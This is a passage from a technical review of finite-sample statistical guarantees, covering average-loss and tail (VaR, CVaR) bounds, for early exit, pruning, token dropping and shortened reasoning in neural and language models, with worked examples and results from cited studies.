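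2. On the second part, the operator computes new p-values and runs fixed-sequence testing in that order, using the largest p-value if there are several risks. The operator then deploys the cheapest combination that passed.

The order was chosen without using the second part of the data, so the argument for fixed-sequence testing still applies. Alvarez notes that earlier researchers used Learn then Test to combine token pruning, early exit and the removal of attention heads (parallel components within a layer) in language models.

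Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for the final test. If the operator splits 1,000 inputs in half, the binomial test allows 18 lost answers in 500, or 3.6%, compared with 4.0% for the full set. This limit is only slightly stricter, and the split lets the operator search 1,200 combinations. A poor first stage can put an unsafe combination near the front of the order, which will usually end the test before it reaches combinations that use less computation. The operator then saves less computation, but the guarantee still holds.

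## What average-loss guarantees have achieved in early exit, pruning and token dropping

Researchers have used these tests to choose exit thresholds, pruning ratios and token budgets. The certified savings range from more than three-quarters of the computation to none. These percentages are hard to compare across techniques, because one study counts layers, another weights and a third input tokens. It is more useful to compare methods within one study that meet the same limit on loss, because this shows what else determines the saving.

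### Early exit in text generation

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to use risk control for early exit in a model that writes text. Its method is usually called CALM. An image classifier makes one exit decision per input, but a language model can make one for every token, even though each token affects the ones that follow and users judge the finished text.

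CALM connects the two levels by using one threshold λ for all tokens and measuring the loss only on the finished text. For each calibration prompt and each candidate threshold, the model writes its whole output, exiting early at any token where its confidence reaches λ, and the researchers score that output. Each prompt therefore counts as one observation, with a loss between 0 and 1. The bounds require the prompts to be independent but place no conditions on the tokens within an output, so the researchers don't need to model how an early error affects later tokens.

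Schuster and colleagues use two losses. One is the distance between the early-exit text and the original model's text, which requires no labels. The other is how much worse the early-exit text scores than the original's against a human-written reference, with improvements counted as zero. Neither loss requires the texts to match word for word. If the original model produces "the concert was wonderful and long" and the early-exit model swaps the two adjectives, the texts differ from the first adjective onwards, but they are identical under a score based on shared words. Fixed-sequence testing lowers the threshold λ step by step until a value fails the test, which gives 95% confidence that the average loss is within the target.

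Early exit also leaves gaps in the outputs a model stores for later tokens. To process a new token, each layer reads its own outputs for all earlier tokens, but a token that exited after layer 2 has no output at layer 3. CALM fills the gap by copying the layer-2 output upwards. The CALM paper measures the harm from copying alone with an idealised rule that exits at the first layer whose top choice matches the full model's. This rule used an average of 1.53 of the 8 decoder layers per token, and its summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model. Copying therefore did almost no harm, and a perfect confidence score could let the model skip about 80% of the decoder layers.

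Another difficulty is that mistakes early in a text do more damage, because more tokens follow them. CALM therefore starts with a stricter threshold and relaxes it as the text grows. The threshold for token t is

λₜ = 0.9λ + 0.1·exp(−τt/N),

cut off at 0 and 1, where N is the maximum length and τ is a constant that the researchers fix separately for each task. Only λ is left to calibrate, so the operator still tests a simple list of settings.

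The table shows results for an 8-layer model that summarises news articles. The limit on the average loss in ROUGE-L was 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Confidence score | Decoder layers per token | Speed relative to original | Decoder arithmetic relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two token probabilities | 1.73 | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Small trained classifier | 2.30 | 2.1 times | 0.8 times |
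| Similarity between one layer's output and the next | 5.22 | 1.6 times | 0.9 times |

All three versions have the same guarantee. The first is the fastest, but it doubles the arithmetic because it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each layer it tries. It saves time only because the hardware can start on the next layer while these probabilities are being computed. An operator who pays for electricity, or whose processors are already fully loaded, would probably prefer the classifier.

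The saving also depends heavily on the target. With a limit of 0.02, the fastest version needs 3.75 layers instead of 1.73. When the loss is the distance from the original's text and the limit is 0.1, it needs 5.73 layers, and the similarity score saves nothing. For short answers to questions, the model used 1.65 layers per token but ran only 1.6 times as fast, because early exit speeds up only the writing, which takes not much longer than reading the passage when answers are this short.

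A limit of 0.05 allows a loss of up to 13% of the original model's score, which is about 0.38. The average score drops by less than the loss, because the loss doesn't count gains on summaries that improve.

### Early exit with 100 calibration inputs

CALM's calibration sets held thousands of prompts. Jazbec and colleagues tested how much computation early exit can save with far fewer calibration examples. They calibrated four early-exit image classifiers on 100 ImageNet photographs each and limited the net drop in accuracy to 5 percentage points. The networks evaluated about 61% fewer layers on average with the guarantee in expectation, compared with about 46% fewer with the stronger, high-probability guarantee at 90% confidence. This gap narrowed with 1,000 photographs.

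The 61% figure relies on the conformal theorem whose proof has the gap described in the previous section. The measured losses stayed within the target, so the figure is sound as an experimental result, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The 46% figure is supported by a valid proof.

Jazbec and colleagues also repeated CALM's experiments on summarisation and question answering, with 100 and 1,000 calibration prompts. Upper confidence bounds saved more computation than Learn then Test, probably for the reasons given in the previous section. Learn then Test allows the risk to rise and fall with the threshold, but they argue on theoretical grounds that early exit does not need this. Early exit is only worth using if later exits are better on average, and fixed-sequence testing saves little when they are not.

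This argument is reasonable in practice, but it treats two kinds of monotonicity as one. The researchers check that accuracy improves from one exit to the next, but they need to assume that the risk falls as the threshold rises. The second doesn't follow from the first, because the threshold decides which inputs leave at which exit. Suppose a network has two exits. On 10% of inputs the first exit is right and confident while the last is wrong, and on 20% the first is wrong and unsure while the last is right. The last exit is 10 points more accurate overall. But an intermediate threshold, which accepts the first exit only when it is confident, beats the full network by 10 points, so raising the threshold to 1 increases the risk. The high-probability guarantee still holds in such cases on a finite list of thresholds, where the method amounts to fixed-sequence testing.

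Early exit also saves less computation when the guarantee covers the model's probabilities as well as its answers. Jazbec and colleagues tested a four-exit network that labels every pixel of a street scene. When the loss was the drop in a standard overlap score for the labels, early exit cut the average depth by about 35% under a limit of 0.05 and by 5% to 10% under a limit of 0.01. When the loss was the increase in the Brier loss, it cut the depth by 14% to 19% under the 0.05 limit, and the 0.01 limit allowed no early exits.

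The same method has been applied to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together. In the variant used, the large model rejects a draft only if the two models' probabilities differ by more than a threshold, so the output can differ from what the large model would have produced alone. Calibrating that threshold limits the loss in translation quality.

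### Certified pruning

Alvarez tried fixed-sequence testing on two networks, raising the share of weights removed by one percentage point at a time.

The first test case was a 118,282-parameter network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, with 9,000 images for calibration. With a 5% limit on the error rate and 95% confidence, the procedure removed 78% of the weights. With a 3% limit, it removed 65%. The confidence level mattered less than the limit. At limits of 4% and 5%, lowering the confidence from 95% to 80% did not change the result. This makes sense because, with so many calibration images, the allowance for sampling error is already small.

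Alvarez also compared the certified rule with engineers' usual method of pruning until the observed loss reaches the limit. Loss was the share of changed answers, and the limit was 2%. The usual method removed 73% of the weights and the certified rule, at 90% confidence, removed 71%, so the guarantee meant keeping only two percentage points more of the weights.

The second test case was far less compressible. This network has 13.8 million parameters and outlines polyps in images from colonoscopies. The loss compares the outlines drawn by the original and pruned networks:

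loss = 1 − (area in both outlines)/(area in either outline).

With 465 calibration images and a limit of 5% on the average loss, the procedure removed only 6% of the polyp network's weights. With a limit of 10%, it removed 10%. Both guarantees are valid, but pruning this light is of almost no use to an operator. The test can only certify the versions that the pruning method produces, and Alvarez points out that the network may still have many unnecessary weights that a method better suited to its structure might find.

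In another experiment, the digit network could decline to answer when its confidence was low, and the limit applied to the error rate among the answers it gave. As pruning became heavier, that error rate stayed fairly stable, but the network declined to answer more often. An operator who monitored only the certified error rate would have missed this deterioration.

### A valid guarantee on a poor model

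The same effect is stronger with prediction sets, which are lists of labels that a classifier returns in place of a single answer. The usual guarantee is that the list contains the right label for at least 90% of inputs. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (Shihab, Habib and Mondal, 2026) studied how removing half of a model's weights affects these lists.

Their method starts from a score that is low when the model finds a label plausible:

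s(x, y) = −log p(y | x).

The operator computes this score for the right label of each of n calibration inputs, sorts the scores, and takes the k-th smallest as a cut-off q̂, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With n = 1,024 and α = 10%, k is 923. For each new input, the list contains every label whose score is at most q̂.

This works because, if a future input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, the score of its right label is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores (ignoring ties). The chance that it is among the k lowest is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds however accurate the model is, as long as the operator finished pruning before using the calibration set.

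A worse model simply gets longer lists. Shihab and colleagues tested this on DBpedia-14, a task with 14 topic labels such as company, athlete and album. Wanda and SparseGPT are common methods for choosing which weights to remove.

| Model, with half the weights removed unless stated | Accuracy | Lists containing the right label | Average labels per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no pruning | 78% | 90.2% | 4.5 |
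| Llama-3-8B, SparseGPT | 61% | 90.1% | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SparseGPT | 34.7% | 90.1% | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Wanda | 31.0% | 90.1% | 11.2 |

The third column hardly changes, although the accuracy in the second falls from 78% to 31%. Pruning Llama-3-8B doubled the length of its lists. Someone who included each label at random with probability 0.9, without reading the text, would also produce lists that contain the right label 90% of the time, and those lists would average 12.6 labels. The lists from the smaller model after pruning with Wanda are only 1.4 labels shorter. They meet the guarantee but would be of little help in sorting documents.

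The guarantee applies to the prediction sets, so it doesn't limit how many correct answers the model loses. Pruning lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 17 points, so the model lost correct answers on at least 17% of questions, and a test for a 5% limit would almost certainly have rejected it. An operator who wants prediction sets therefore needs to check a second requirement separately, such as a maximum average set size.

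Shihab and colleagues try to keep the lists short by changing which weights they remove. They add a term to the usual importance score of each weight θⱼ:

θⱼ² · E[(∂s/∂θⱼ)²],

which estimates how much the label scores would move if that weight became zero. For the Qwen model, this reduced the average list from 10.1 labels to 8.6 with SparseGPT and from 11.2 to 9.0 with Wanda. Accuracy rose slightly in the first case and fell slightly in the second. Much of the benefit seems to come from using labelled examples at all, since another method based on gradients reached 9.2 labels with better accuracy. Even the improved versions answered only 30% to 37% of questions correctly.

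Some of the paper's figures for smaller tasks look doubtful. On a news task with four labels, pruning with Wanda gave lists that averaged 3.86 labels and contained the correct one 90% of the time. The lists therefore omit an average of 0.14 labels per article but omit the correct label in 10% of articles, so about 70% of the omitted labels would have to be correct. That is hard to believe of a model that has learned anything about the task. But neither the coverage guarantee nor the conclusion that a weak model can satisfy it depends on these experiments.

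### Token dropping with a second attempt

Tan and colleagues' system recovers some of the answers that a model gets wrong when a selection rule drops tokens. For each question about an image, it first runs the model on 64 of the 576 image tokens and accepts the answer if the model's confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it runs the original model on all the tokens and returns that answer. The loss is the share of answers that differ from the original model's, so calibration needs no labels.

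The POPE benchmark has 18 questions about each photograph, and questions about the same photograph are not independent. The researchers therefore treat each photograph as one unit and average the loss over its questions. They use conformal risk control with a 2% limit on the average loss, and calibrate on 250 of the 500 photographs. The average loss observed in calibration can then be at most 1.6%, because the formula adds 0.4 points for one hypothetical extra photograph on which every answer changes.

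This design satisfies the strict condition of conformal risk control, which ordinary early exit often breaks. Raising the threshold can only replace a first answer with the original model's answer, which has zero loss by definition, so the loss on every photograph never increases as the system becomes more cautious. This would no longer hold with three or more stages, because an intermediate stage could change an answer that the first stage had left unchanged. The researchers would then use the monotone version of the loss from the previous section.

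At the same 2% limit, the selection rule greatly affected how many tokens the language model read before it answered. This count includes both attempts and is given as a share of the tokens the original model reads.

| Selection rule for the first attempt | Answers changed in the first attempt | Tokens read, relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that avoid redundant tokens | 5% to 7% | 32% to 36% |
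| CLS attention | 12% | 73% |
| FastV | 21% | 105% |

One of the rules in the first row, which aims only to cover the whole image, needed 36%. An operator using FastV would use fewer tokens with pruning turned off.

A poor confidence score increases token use without affecting the guarantee. Suppose the first attempt uses 20% of the tokens and changes 6% of the answers, and the operator must reduce that 6% to 1.6%. With a perfect confidence score, the system could rerun exactly the questions whose answers changed, for a total of 20% + 6% = 26% of the tokens. With a random score, it would have to rerun about 73% of all questions to catch enough of the changed answers, for a total of 93%. Both systems satisfy the limit because the operator chooses the threshold by counting changed answers on the calibration photographs. The confidence score only determines the order in which questions go to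 the original model, so with a poor order, most questions must be rerun before the count is low enough.

The measured values agree with this calculation. For the rules that avoid redundant tokens, a perfect confidence score would have needed 25% to 27% of the tokens, and a random score would have needed 89% to 97%. The model's real confidence achieved 85% to 89% of the possible saving. With FastV it achieved only 18%, because FastV often deletes the object that the question is about, and the model's answer is then a high-confidence "no". Catching those errors requires a threshold so high that most questions go through both attempts.

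The system reruns every input with a confidence score below the threshold, so the changed answers that remain within the 2% reach the user as errors with high confidence scores.

Pruning saved time mainly when the system processed questions in batches. With the coverage rule and batches of 32, it answered all 9,000 questions in 207 seconds, compared with 477 for the original model. With one question at a time, pruning saved little. On GQA, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, the best rules changed 18% to 20% of the answers at the first attempt, and the system needed 72% to 80% of the original's tokens. Larger and newer models showed a similar pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the coverage rule needed 52% of the tokens on POPE and 87% on GQA.

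Tan and colleagues also tried choosing the number of tokens before the first answer, based on how well the kept tokens covered the image. This method used 70% to 77% of the tokens on POPE, about twice as many as the two-attempt system. Tokens that cover the image well can still leave out a particular object, whereas the model's first answer gives at least some indication of whether that object's tokens were kept.

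### Shortened reasoning

Many recent methods determine when to stop a reasoning model, but few have a finite-sample bound. Dong and colleagues list nine earlier stopping rules, which rely on signals such as the confidence of a provisional answer, its stability or the model's internal activations. Two of the nine, *Thought Calibration* (2025) and *Conformal Thinking*, have such a bound. *Thought Calibration* applies Learn then Test to a predictor trained on internal activations.

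In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang and colleagues use separate thresholds for stopping with an answer and for giving up. The upper threshold stops the reasoning when the model is confident, and the loss is 1 if the answer at that point is wrong. The lower threshold stops the reasoning when progress is too slow. Its loss is the share of the remaining steps, including the current one, at which the model would have had the right answer. If ten steps remain and the model would have been right at four of them, the loss is 0.4.

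A constant lower threshold would work badly, because it would stop the model only when its confidence fell. The researchers instead use a threshold that rises with the number of tokens, so the model has to become more confident on a schedule in order to continue:

λ₋(t) = l + (u − l)/(1 + exp(−c(ωₜ − sB))).

Here ωₜ is the number of tokens so far, B is the maximum, l and u are the lowest and highest values of the threshold, and c and s control how steeply and how late it rises.

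One experiment calibrated Qwen3-8B on 40 random sets of 50 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The risk on the remaining problems often exceeded the target when thresholds were chosen without a margin for chance, but stayed below it when they were chosen with upper confidence bounds. Fifty problems are enough for a valid guarantee but not a strict one, because even with no errors among them, the upper limit on the risk at 90% confidence is 4.5%.

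The lower threshold is most useful when the model cannot solve many of the questions. The researchers mixed competition problems with graduate-level science questions to control the share that the model could solve. When it could solve three-quarters of them, the upper threshold accounted for most of the savings. When it could solve half or fewer, the upper threshold alone saved little, because the model never became confident on the hard questions and kept generating until it reached the token limit. Adding the lower threshold reduced token use while keeping accuracy similar.

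The guarantee is weaker when both thresholds are in use. Wang and colleagues set the upper threshold first, then hold it fixed while calibrating the lower one, and they acknowledge that this loses some rigour. Adding the lower threshold changes which questions reach the upper one, so the bound for the upper threshold could fail if the system mostly stopped early on questions it could have solved. They consider this unlikely in practice. Applying Learn then Test to pairs of thresholds would avoid the problem but require testing many more settings.

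Dong and colleagues compared certified stopping rules with the simplest alternative, capping the reasoning on every question at the same number of tokens. Their learned rule prompts the model for a provisional answer at up to 14 points. At each point, a small classifier uses eight features, including the answer's confidence and how long it has stayed the same, to predict whether stopping now would lose an answer that full reasoning would get right. They put both kinds of rule through the same test, with a limit of 5% on lost answers at 95% confidence.

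Over 15 combinations of model and task, the fixed budget saved 20.5% of the generated tokens on average and the learned rule 22.7%. The averages conceal large differences in both directions:

| Task and model | Fixed budget | Learned rule | Better of the two, chosen on calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic), Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% | 49.8% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% | 21.5% |
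| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice), Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% | 32.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Average of all 15 combinations | 20.5% | 22.7% | 23.7% |

The learned rule was clearly better for the Qwen3 models on free-form mathematics, but the fixed budget saved more on MMLU-Pro with all four models. A comparison with full reasoning alone would have made the learned rule look worthwhile on both. Simpler rules that use a single signal did worse still. Certifying four of them together saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. As with token dropping, if a signal is sometimes high for a wrong answer, the certified threshold has to be very strict, and most questions run for longer than they need to.

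The overhead of asking for provisional answers also matters. If the serving software keeps the model's cached reasoning, each request uses only a few tokens. Otherwise the operator has to resend the whole reasoning twice, once to get the answer and once to continue. A fixed budget avoids most of this overhead because it interrupts each question at most once. Across the three levels of overhead that Dong and colleagues considered, always using the learned rule would have given up as much as 27.4 percentage points of savings on some workload. In a trial where the software kept the cache, average response time fell in proportion to the number of generated tokens.

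They recommend testing both kinds of rule on calibration data from the actual workload, since a certificate from one task may not hold on another, and deploying whichever certified rule saves more. This works well with enough data, but each kind of rule then gets only half of the permitted error probability. With the 99 calibration questions available on GPQA-Diamond, a single kind of rule tested at the 5% level may lose one answer, but if two kinds are tested at 2.5% each, neither may lose any. That stricter limit probably explains much of the drop in savings for Qwen3-32B, from 19.2% with the learned rule alone to 7.6% with a choice between the two.

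## Bounding the tail of the loss

Every guarantee so far limits the average loss. A tail guarantee limits the largest losses, so it can rule out a compressed or accelerated model whose average loss is acceptable. It needs more data than a limit on the average and is useful only for some kinds of loss.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Suppose an operator tests two cheaper versions of a summarisation model on ten documents. The loss on each document is how far the cheaper version's summary scores below the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table lists each version's losses from smallest to largest.

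| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Version B | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Both versions have an average loss of 0.10. To compare their tails, let F(x) be the share of inputs with a loss of at most x. The value-at-risk (VaR) at level β is the β-quantile of the loss:

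VaR_β = inf{x : F(x) ≥ β}.

At a level of 80%, VaR is the eighth loss, which is 0.10 for both versions. VaR does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it, so version A's worst loss could rise from 0.50 to 1 without changing its VaR.

The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean loss of the worst-off fraction π:

CVaR_π = (1/π) ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from 1 − π to 1.

For the worst 20%, the CVaR is the average of the two largest losses, which is 0.40 for version A and 0.115 for version B. If the fraction doesn't cover a whole number of inputs, the last input counts in part. The worst 25% of ten documents is two and a half documents, so half of the third-largest loss is included, and version A's CVaR is (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.05)/2.5 = 0.34.

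### The largest of 299 losses

A quantile is the easiest part of the tail to bound. Suppose the operator has settled on one version and measures its loss on 299 independent inputs. Let q be the true 99th percentile. Each input has at most a 99% chance of a loss below q, so the chance that all 299 losses are below q is at most

0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95%.

In every other case, at least one measured loss reaches q, so the largest does too. The operator can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of future inputs will have a loss greater than the largest in the sample. In general, the largest of n losses bounds the (1 − π)-quantile with confidence 1 − δ if (1 − π)ⁿ ≤ δ. For the 95th percentile at 95% confidence, 59 inputs are enough.

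This method, which Wilks published in 1941, is the binomial test in another form. If a loss above t counts as a failure, then a limit of t on the 95th percentile is the same as a 5% limit on the failure rate. With 100 inputs and 90% confidence, the binomial test for a 5% limit allows one failure, so the second-largest loss is a valid limit on the 95th percentile. With 1,000 inputs, the fifth-largest loss bounds the 99th percentile with 95% confidence.

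Nuclear engineers use the same formula to decide how many simulations to run. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested it on normally distributed data in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*. The largest of 299 values overestimated the 99th percentile by 24% on average, while the fifth-largest of 913 values overestimated it by 11%. More data therefore makes the limit tighter as well as more reliable between samples.

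### Quantile risk control

A limit on CVaR needs limits on all the quantiles in the tail together. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, obtain them in four steps:

1. Sort the n calibration losses, so that X₁ is the smallest and Xₙ the largest.
2. Find numbers b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, F(Xᵢ) ≥ bᵢ for every i.
3. Assume the worst distribution that these limits allow. Between Xᵢ and Xᵢ₊₁, F could be as low as bᵢ. Above Xₙ, a share 1 − bₙ of inputs could have the maximum possible loss.
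4. Read off the results. The limit on VaR_u is the smallest Xᵢ with bᵢ ≥ u, or the maximum possible loss if there is none. The limit on CVaR is the average of these limits over the worst-off fraction.

The second step works for any loss distribution. If the losses have no ties, F(Xᵢ) has the same distribution as the i-th smallest of n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and ties can only make it larger. We can therefore compute each bᵢ before measuring any losses.

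A simplified version uses only the largest loss. With 100 inputs and 90% confidence, b₁₀₀ is 0.1^(1/100), or 97.7%, so up to 2.3% of future inputs could lose more than anything in the sample. If the largest observed loss is 0.30 and the maximum possible is 1, the CVaR of the worst 10% is at most

(7.7% × 0.30 + 2.3% × 1)/10% = 0.46.

Half of this limit comes from losses the operator has never seen. Even if all 100 losses were zero, the limit would be 0.23.

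The tail bound depends heavily on the choice of the numbers bᵢ. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method subtracts the same margin from every observed share i/n. With 500 inputs and 95% confidence, that margin is 5.5 percentage points, so the bound treats 5.5% of inputs as having the maximum loss. The Berk–Jones method uses smaller margins near the ends, where the ordered values vary less. Snell and colleagues add a truncated version that drops the limits on small losses, which do not affect the tail, and leaves more of the permitted error for the remaining limits.

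An operator who cares about a single CVaR can instead reuse the bounds for averages. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that

CVaR_π = min over t of {t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/π},

where L is the loss. Any fixed t gives a value at least as high as the CVaR. Suppose the operator sets t = 0.10 before looking at the data, and finds that the average excess over 0.10 is at most 0.01. The CVaR of the worst 5% is then at most 0.10 + 0.01/0.05 = 0.30.

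### How tight the limits are

Snell and colleagues tested their method on MS-COCO, a set of photographs that can show up to 80 kinds of object. A model lists every kind whose score passes a threshold. The loss averages the share of present kinds that the list omits and the share of absent kinds that it includes. In each of 1,000 trials, they used 500 photographs to choose among 500 thresholds and another 1,500 to check the result. The confidence level was 95%.

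| Quantity | Tightest limit | Observed value |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| 90th percentile | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Mean loss of the worst 10% | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The limit on the CVaR is about twice the observed value, and much of this gap comes from the number of thresholds. The researchers divide δ by 500 to allow for the choice among 500 thresholds, so the limit at each one must hold with 99.99% confidence. With only 500 photographs, the method must then treat at least 1.8% of inputs as having the maximum loss, which alone adds at least 0.18 to the limit. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin grows to 9.6 points, so maximum losses fill almost all of the worst 10% and the resulting limit is 0.971.

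An operator choosing an exit threshold can avoid most of this penalty with fixed-sequence testing, which uses the full δ at every setting. A setting passes if its CVaR limit is below the target. With 500 inputs, the share of unseen maximum losses would fall from 1.8% to about 0.6%.

The limits in the experiment were also very conservative. At 95% confidence, up to 50 of the 1,000 trials could have exceeded the CVaR limit, but none did.

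Choosing a setting for its low average loss can leave a worse tail. On a set of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, the threshold with the lowest upper bound on average loss (0.147) had an upper bound of 0.700 on CVaR. When Snell and colleagues chose the threshold to minimize the CVaR bound instead, that bound fell to 0.570 and the bound on average loss rose to 0.241.

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a less cautious method, which limits the loss on a batch of m future inputs. The n calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 intervals. If all the inputs are independent and no losses tie, every way of distributing the m future losses among these intervals is equally likely. With two calibration losses and two future ones, for example, there are six ways, so the chance that both future losses exceed both calibration losses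 is one in six. For each way, the method sets every future loss to the top of its interval and computes the CVaR. The limit is a value that this CVaR exceeds in at most a fraction δ of the ways. The method of Snell and colleagues is more cautious partly because it requires all the limits bᵢ to hold together, whereas an operator only needs the resulting limit on the CVaR to hold.

Shi and colleagues compared the methods with 200 calibration inputs and batches of 500. The loss was the share of correct labels that the model missed, and the target was a mean loss of at most 0.40 for the worst 20%, at 90% confidence. On MS-COCO, the truncated Berk–Jones method met the target in all 1,000 trials, but its CVaR was only about 0.08, far below 0.40, and the model had to list 6.8 labels per photograph to reach it. The new method met the target in 96% of trials, with 3.3 labels per photograph and a CVaR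 of about 0.32. A rival method from 2025, whose guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit, met the target in 84% of trials, below the required 90%.

The new method assumes that each input's loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, a condition that early exit often breaks.

### When an answer is only right or wrong

Tail measures add nothing to the average if every loss is 0 or 1. Let p be the share of lost answers. If π is at most p, every input in the worst-off fraction is a lost answer, and the CVaR is 1. If π is larger, the fraction contains all the lost answers and some inputs with no loss, so the mean is p/π. Together,

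CVaR_π = min(1, p/π),

as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. In the first section's example, a service lost 20 answers in 1,000, and the worst 5% of questions had a mean loss of 40%. That figure is simply 2% divided by 5%. A limit of 40% on this CVaR and a limit of 2% on the average are the same requirement, and the binomial test certifies both. The VaR is even less informative, because it can only be 0 or 1.

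The tail is informative when the same average loss can be spread across inputs in different ways. This is true of summary scores, of the overlap between two outlines of a polyp, and of lost answers if the operator averages them by user, document or image. Averaging by user makes each user one observation. Suppose two services each lose 2% of their answers. In the first, every user loses 2 answers in 100. In the second, 5% of users lose 40 in 100 and the rest lose none. The CVaR of the worst 5% of users is 2% in the first service and 40% in the second.

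Averages over a few answers are noisy, and this noise inflates the tail. If every user has the same 2% risk of losing each answer and asks ten questions, the unluckiest 5% of users will still lose about 13% of their answers. Those losses are real, but they are not evidence that the compressed or accelerated model serves these users worse than anyone else. A noisy grader also inflates the tail, because the largest drops in score will include many grading errors. Grading each output several times and averaging the scores reduces this effect.

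Choosing a model at random for each request can also turn a 0–1 loss into a graded one. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five models that are each right on 90% of inputs, so each has a CVaR of 1 over its worst 10%. If at most one model is wrong on any given input, and a service picks one of the five at random for each request, no input has an expected loss above 0.2. The CVaR then falls to 0.2, while average accuracy stays at 90%.

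### Every group above a given size

CVaR also limits the losses of groups. A group that makes up a share π of inputs cannot have a higher mean loss than the π of inputs with the highest losses, and neither can a larger group. It follows that

mean loss of any group with share at least π ≤ CVaR_π.

A lower limit would not cover every such group, because the worst-off inputs are themselves a group of this size. (If several inputs tie at the boundary, some may have to be counted in part.) *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses this equivalence to test models without a list of groups. The operator does not need to know who the users are, and the limit also covers combinations such as older Finnish speakers with long documents.

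Because the limit covers every possible group, it is often far too loose for any real one. For 0–1 losses, it is the same ε/π limit on a diluted loss. It can also be too loose for graded losses. Suppose 10% of the documents in every language have a loss of 0.5 and the rest have none. Every language then has a mean loss of 0.05, but the CVaR of the worst 10% is 0.5. An operator who used that CVaR as the limit for a language with 10% of the traffic would overstate its loss tenfold.

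Li and colleagues reduce this gap by restricting the groups to those that chosen attributes can define, such as age, language or the length of the prompt. Writing Z for these attributes, they first estimate the mean loss for each value of Z,

μ(Z) = E[ℓ | Z],

and then take the CVaR of μ(Z) instead of the CVaR of the individual losses. In the example with languages, this gives 0.05. However, someone has to fit a model to estimate μ, and the error in the final figure depends on how well that model predicts losses. The limits of Snell and colleagues need no such model.

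The operator must also choose the smallest group size to protect. In a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues suggest 5%, the share of the least-represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over. They also fix the highest acceptable mean loss and find the smallest group size for which that limit holds. An operator who can name the groups in advance can test each one separately instead.

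### Losses without a maximum, and the largest loss

CVaR is also an average, so a limit on it also requires a known maximum loss. Suppose one input in a million has an additional loss of a million times c. A sample of 1,000 inputs will contain none of these inputs 99.9% of the time, but they raise the average loss by c, which can be arbitrarily large. A limit that held for every possible distribution would therefore have to be infinite in almost every sample. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the general result, the Bahadur–Savage theorem.

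An operator who does not want to cap the loss can instead assume a limit on how heavy its tail is. *Can we have it all?* (2025) does this by restricting the moments of the loss (the averages of its powers). The sample cannot confirm this assumption because it may not include the inputs that would violate it.

Bounding a quantile of the loss requires neither a cap on the loss nor an extra assumption. For example, the largest of 299 measured KL divergences is an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. The remaining 1% of inputs can have a divergence of any size.

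For the same reason, no sample can put a useful limit on the largest loss, even if losses have a known maximum. A tiny share of inputs could have the maximum loss and be absent from the sample, so the only limit that is always valid is the maximum itself. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) show that the largest error can exceed a valid limit on a high percentile in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*. They simulated optical processors whose parts vary slightly between devices, and tested 120 models on 1,000 random devices each. They also searched for bad devices within the permitted variation. For every model, the search found a device with a larger error than any of the 1,000. Its error was between 1.08 and 3.06 times an ordered-value limit on the 99th percentile. That limit was still valid, because such devices are very rare in random samples.

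Extrapolating the tail was not a reliable substitute for the search. For two of the four tasks, the fitted curve's upper limit on the error was lower than an error the search had already found.

### Tail limits for compressed and accelerated models

A literature search found no finite-sample bound on the tail of the loss over inputs for a compressed or accelerated model. The search covered early exit, pruning, quantization, speculative decoding and model cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes some questions to larger ones. It did not cover token dropping separately.

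Some recent work comes close to bounding the tail. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) divides the permitted risk among the stages of a cascade, but its guarantee covers only the expected rate of accepted wrong answers. *BayesQ* (2025) reports, without a guarantee, a figure it calls CVaR for models with 3-bit weights. It sorts inputs by the model's predicted probability instead of by loss, so the figure is an error rate among the least confident answers. One of its image classifiers is wrong on 29.7% of images, so the true CVaR for the worst 5% would be 1, but the paper reports 0.41.

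*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) has the most similar design, although it does not study compressed models. It compares a heuristic written by a language model with the existing one on the same workloads, and bounds the CVaR of the difference in cost. An operator could bound the difference in scores between an original model and its compressed or accelerated version in the same way, because the method of Snell and colleagues works for any bounded loss.

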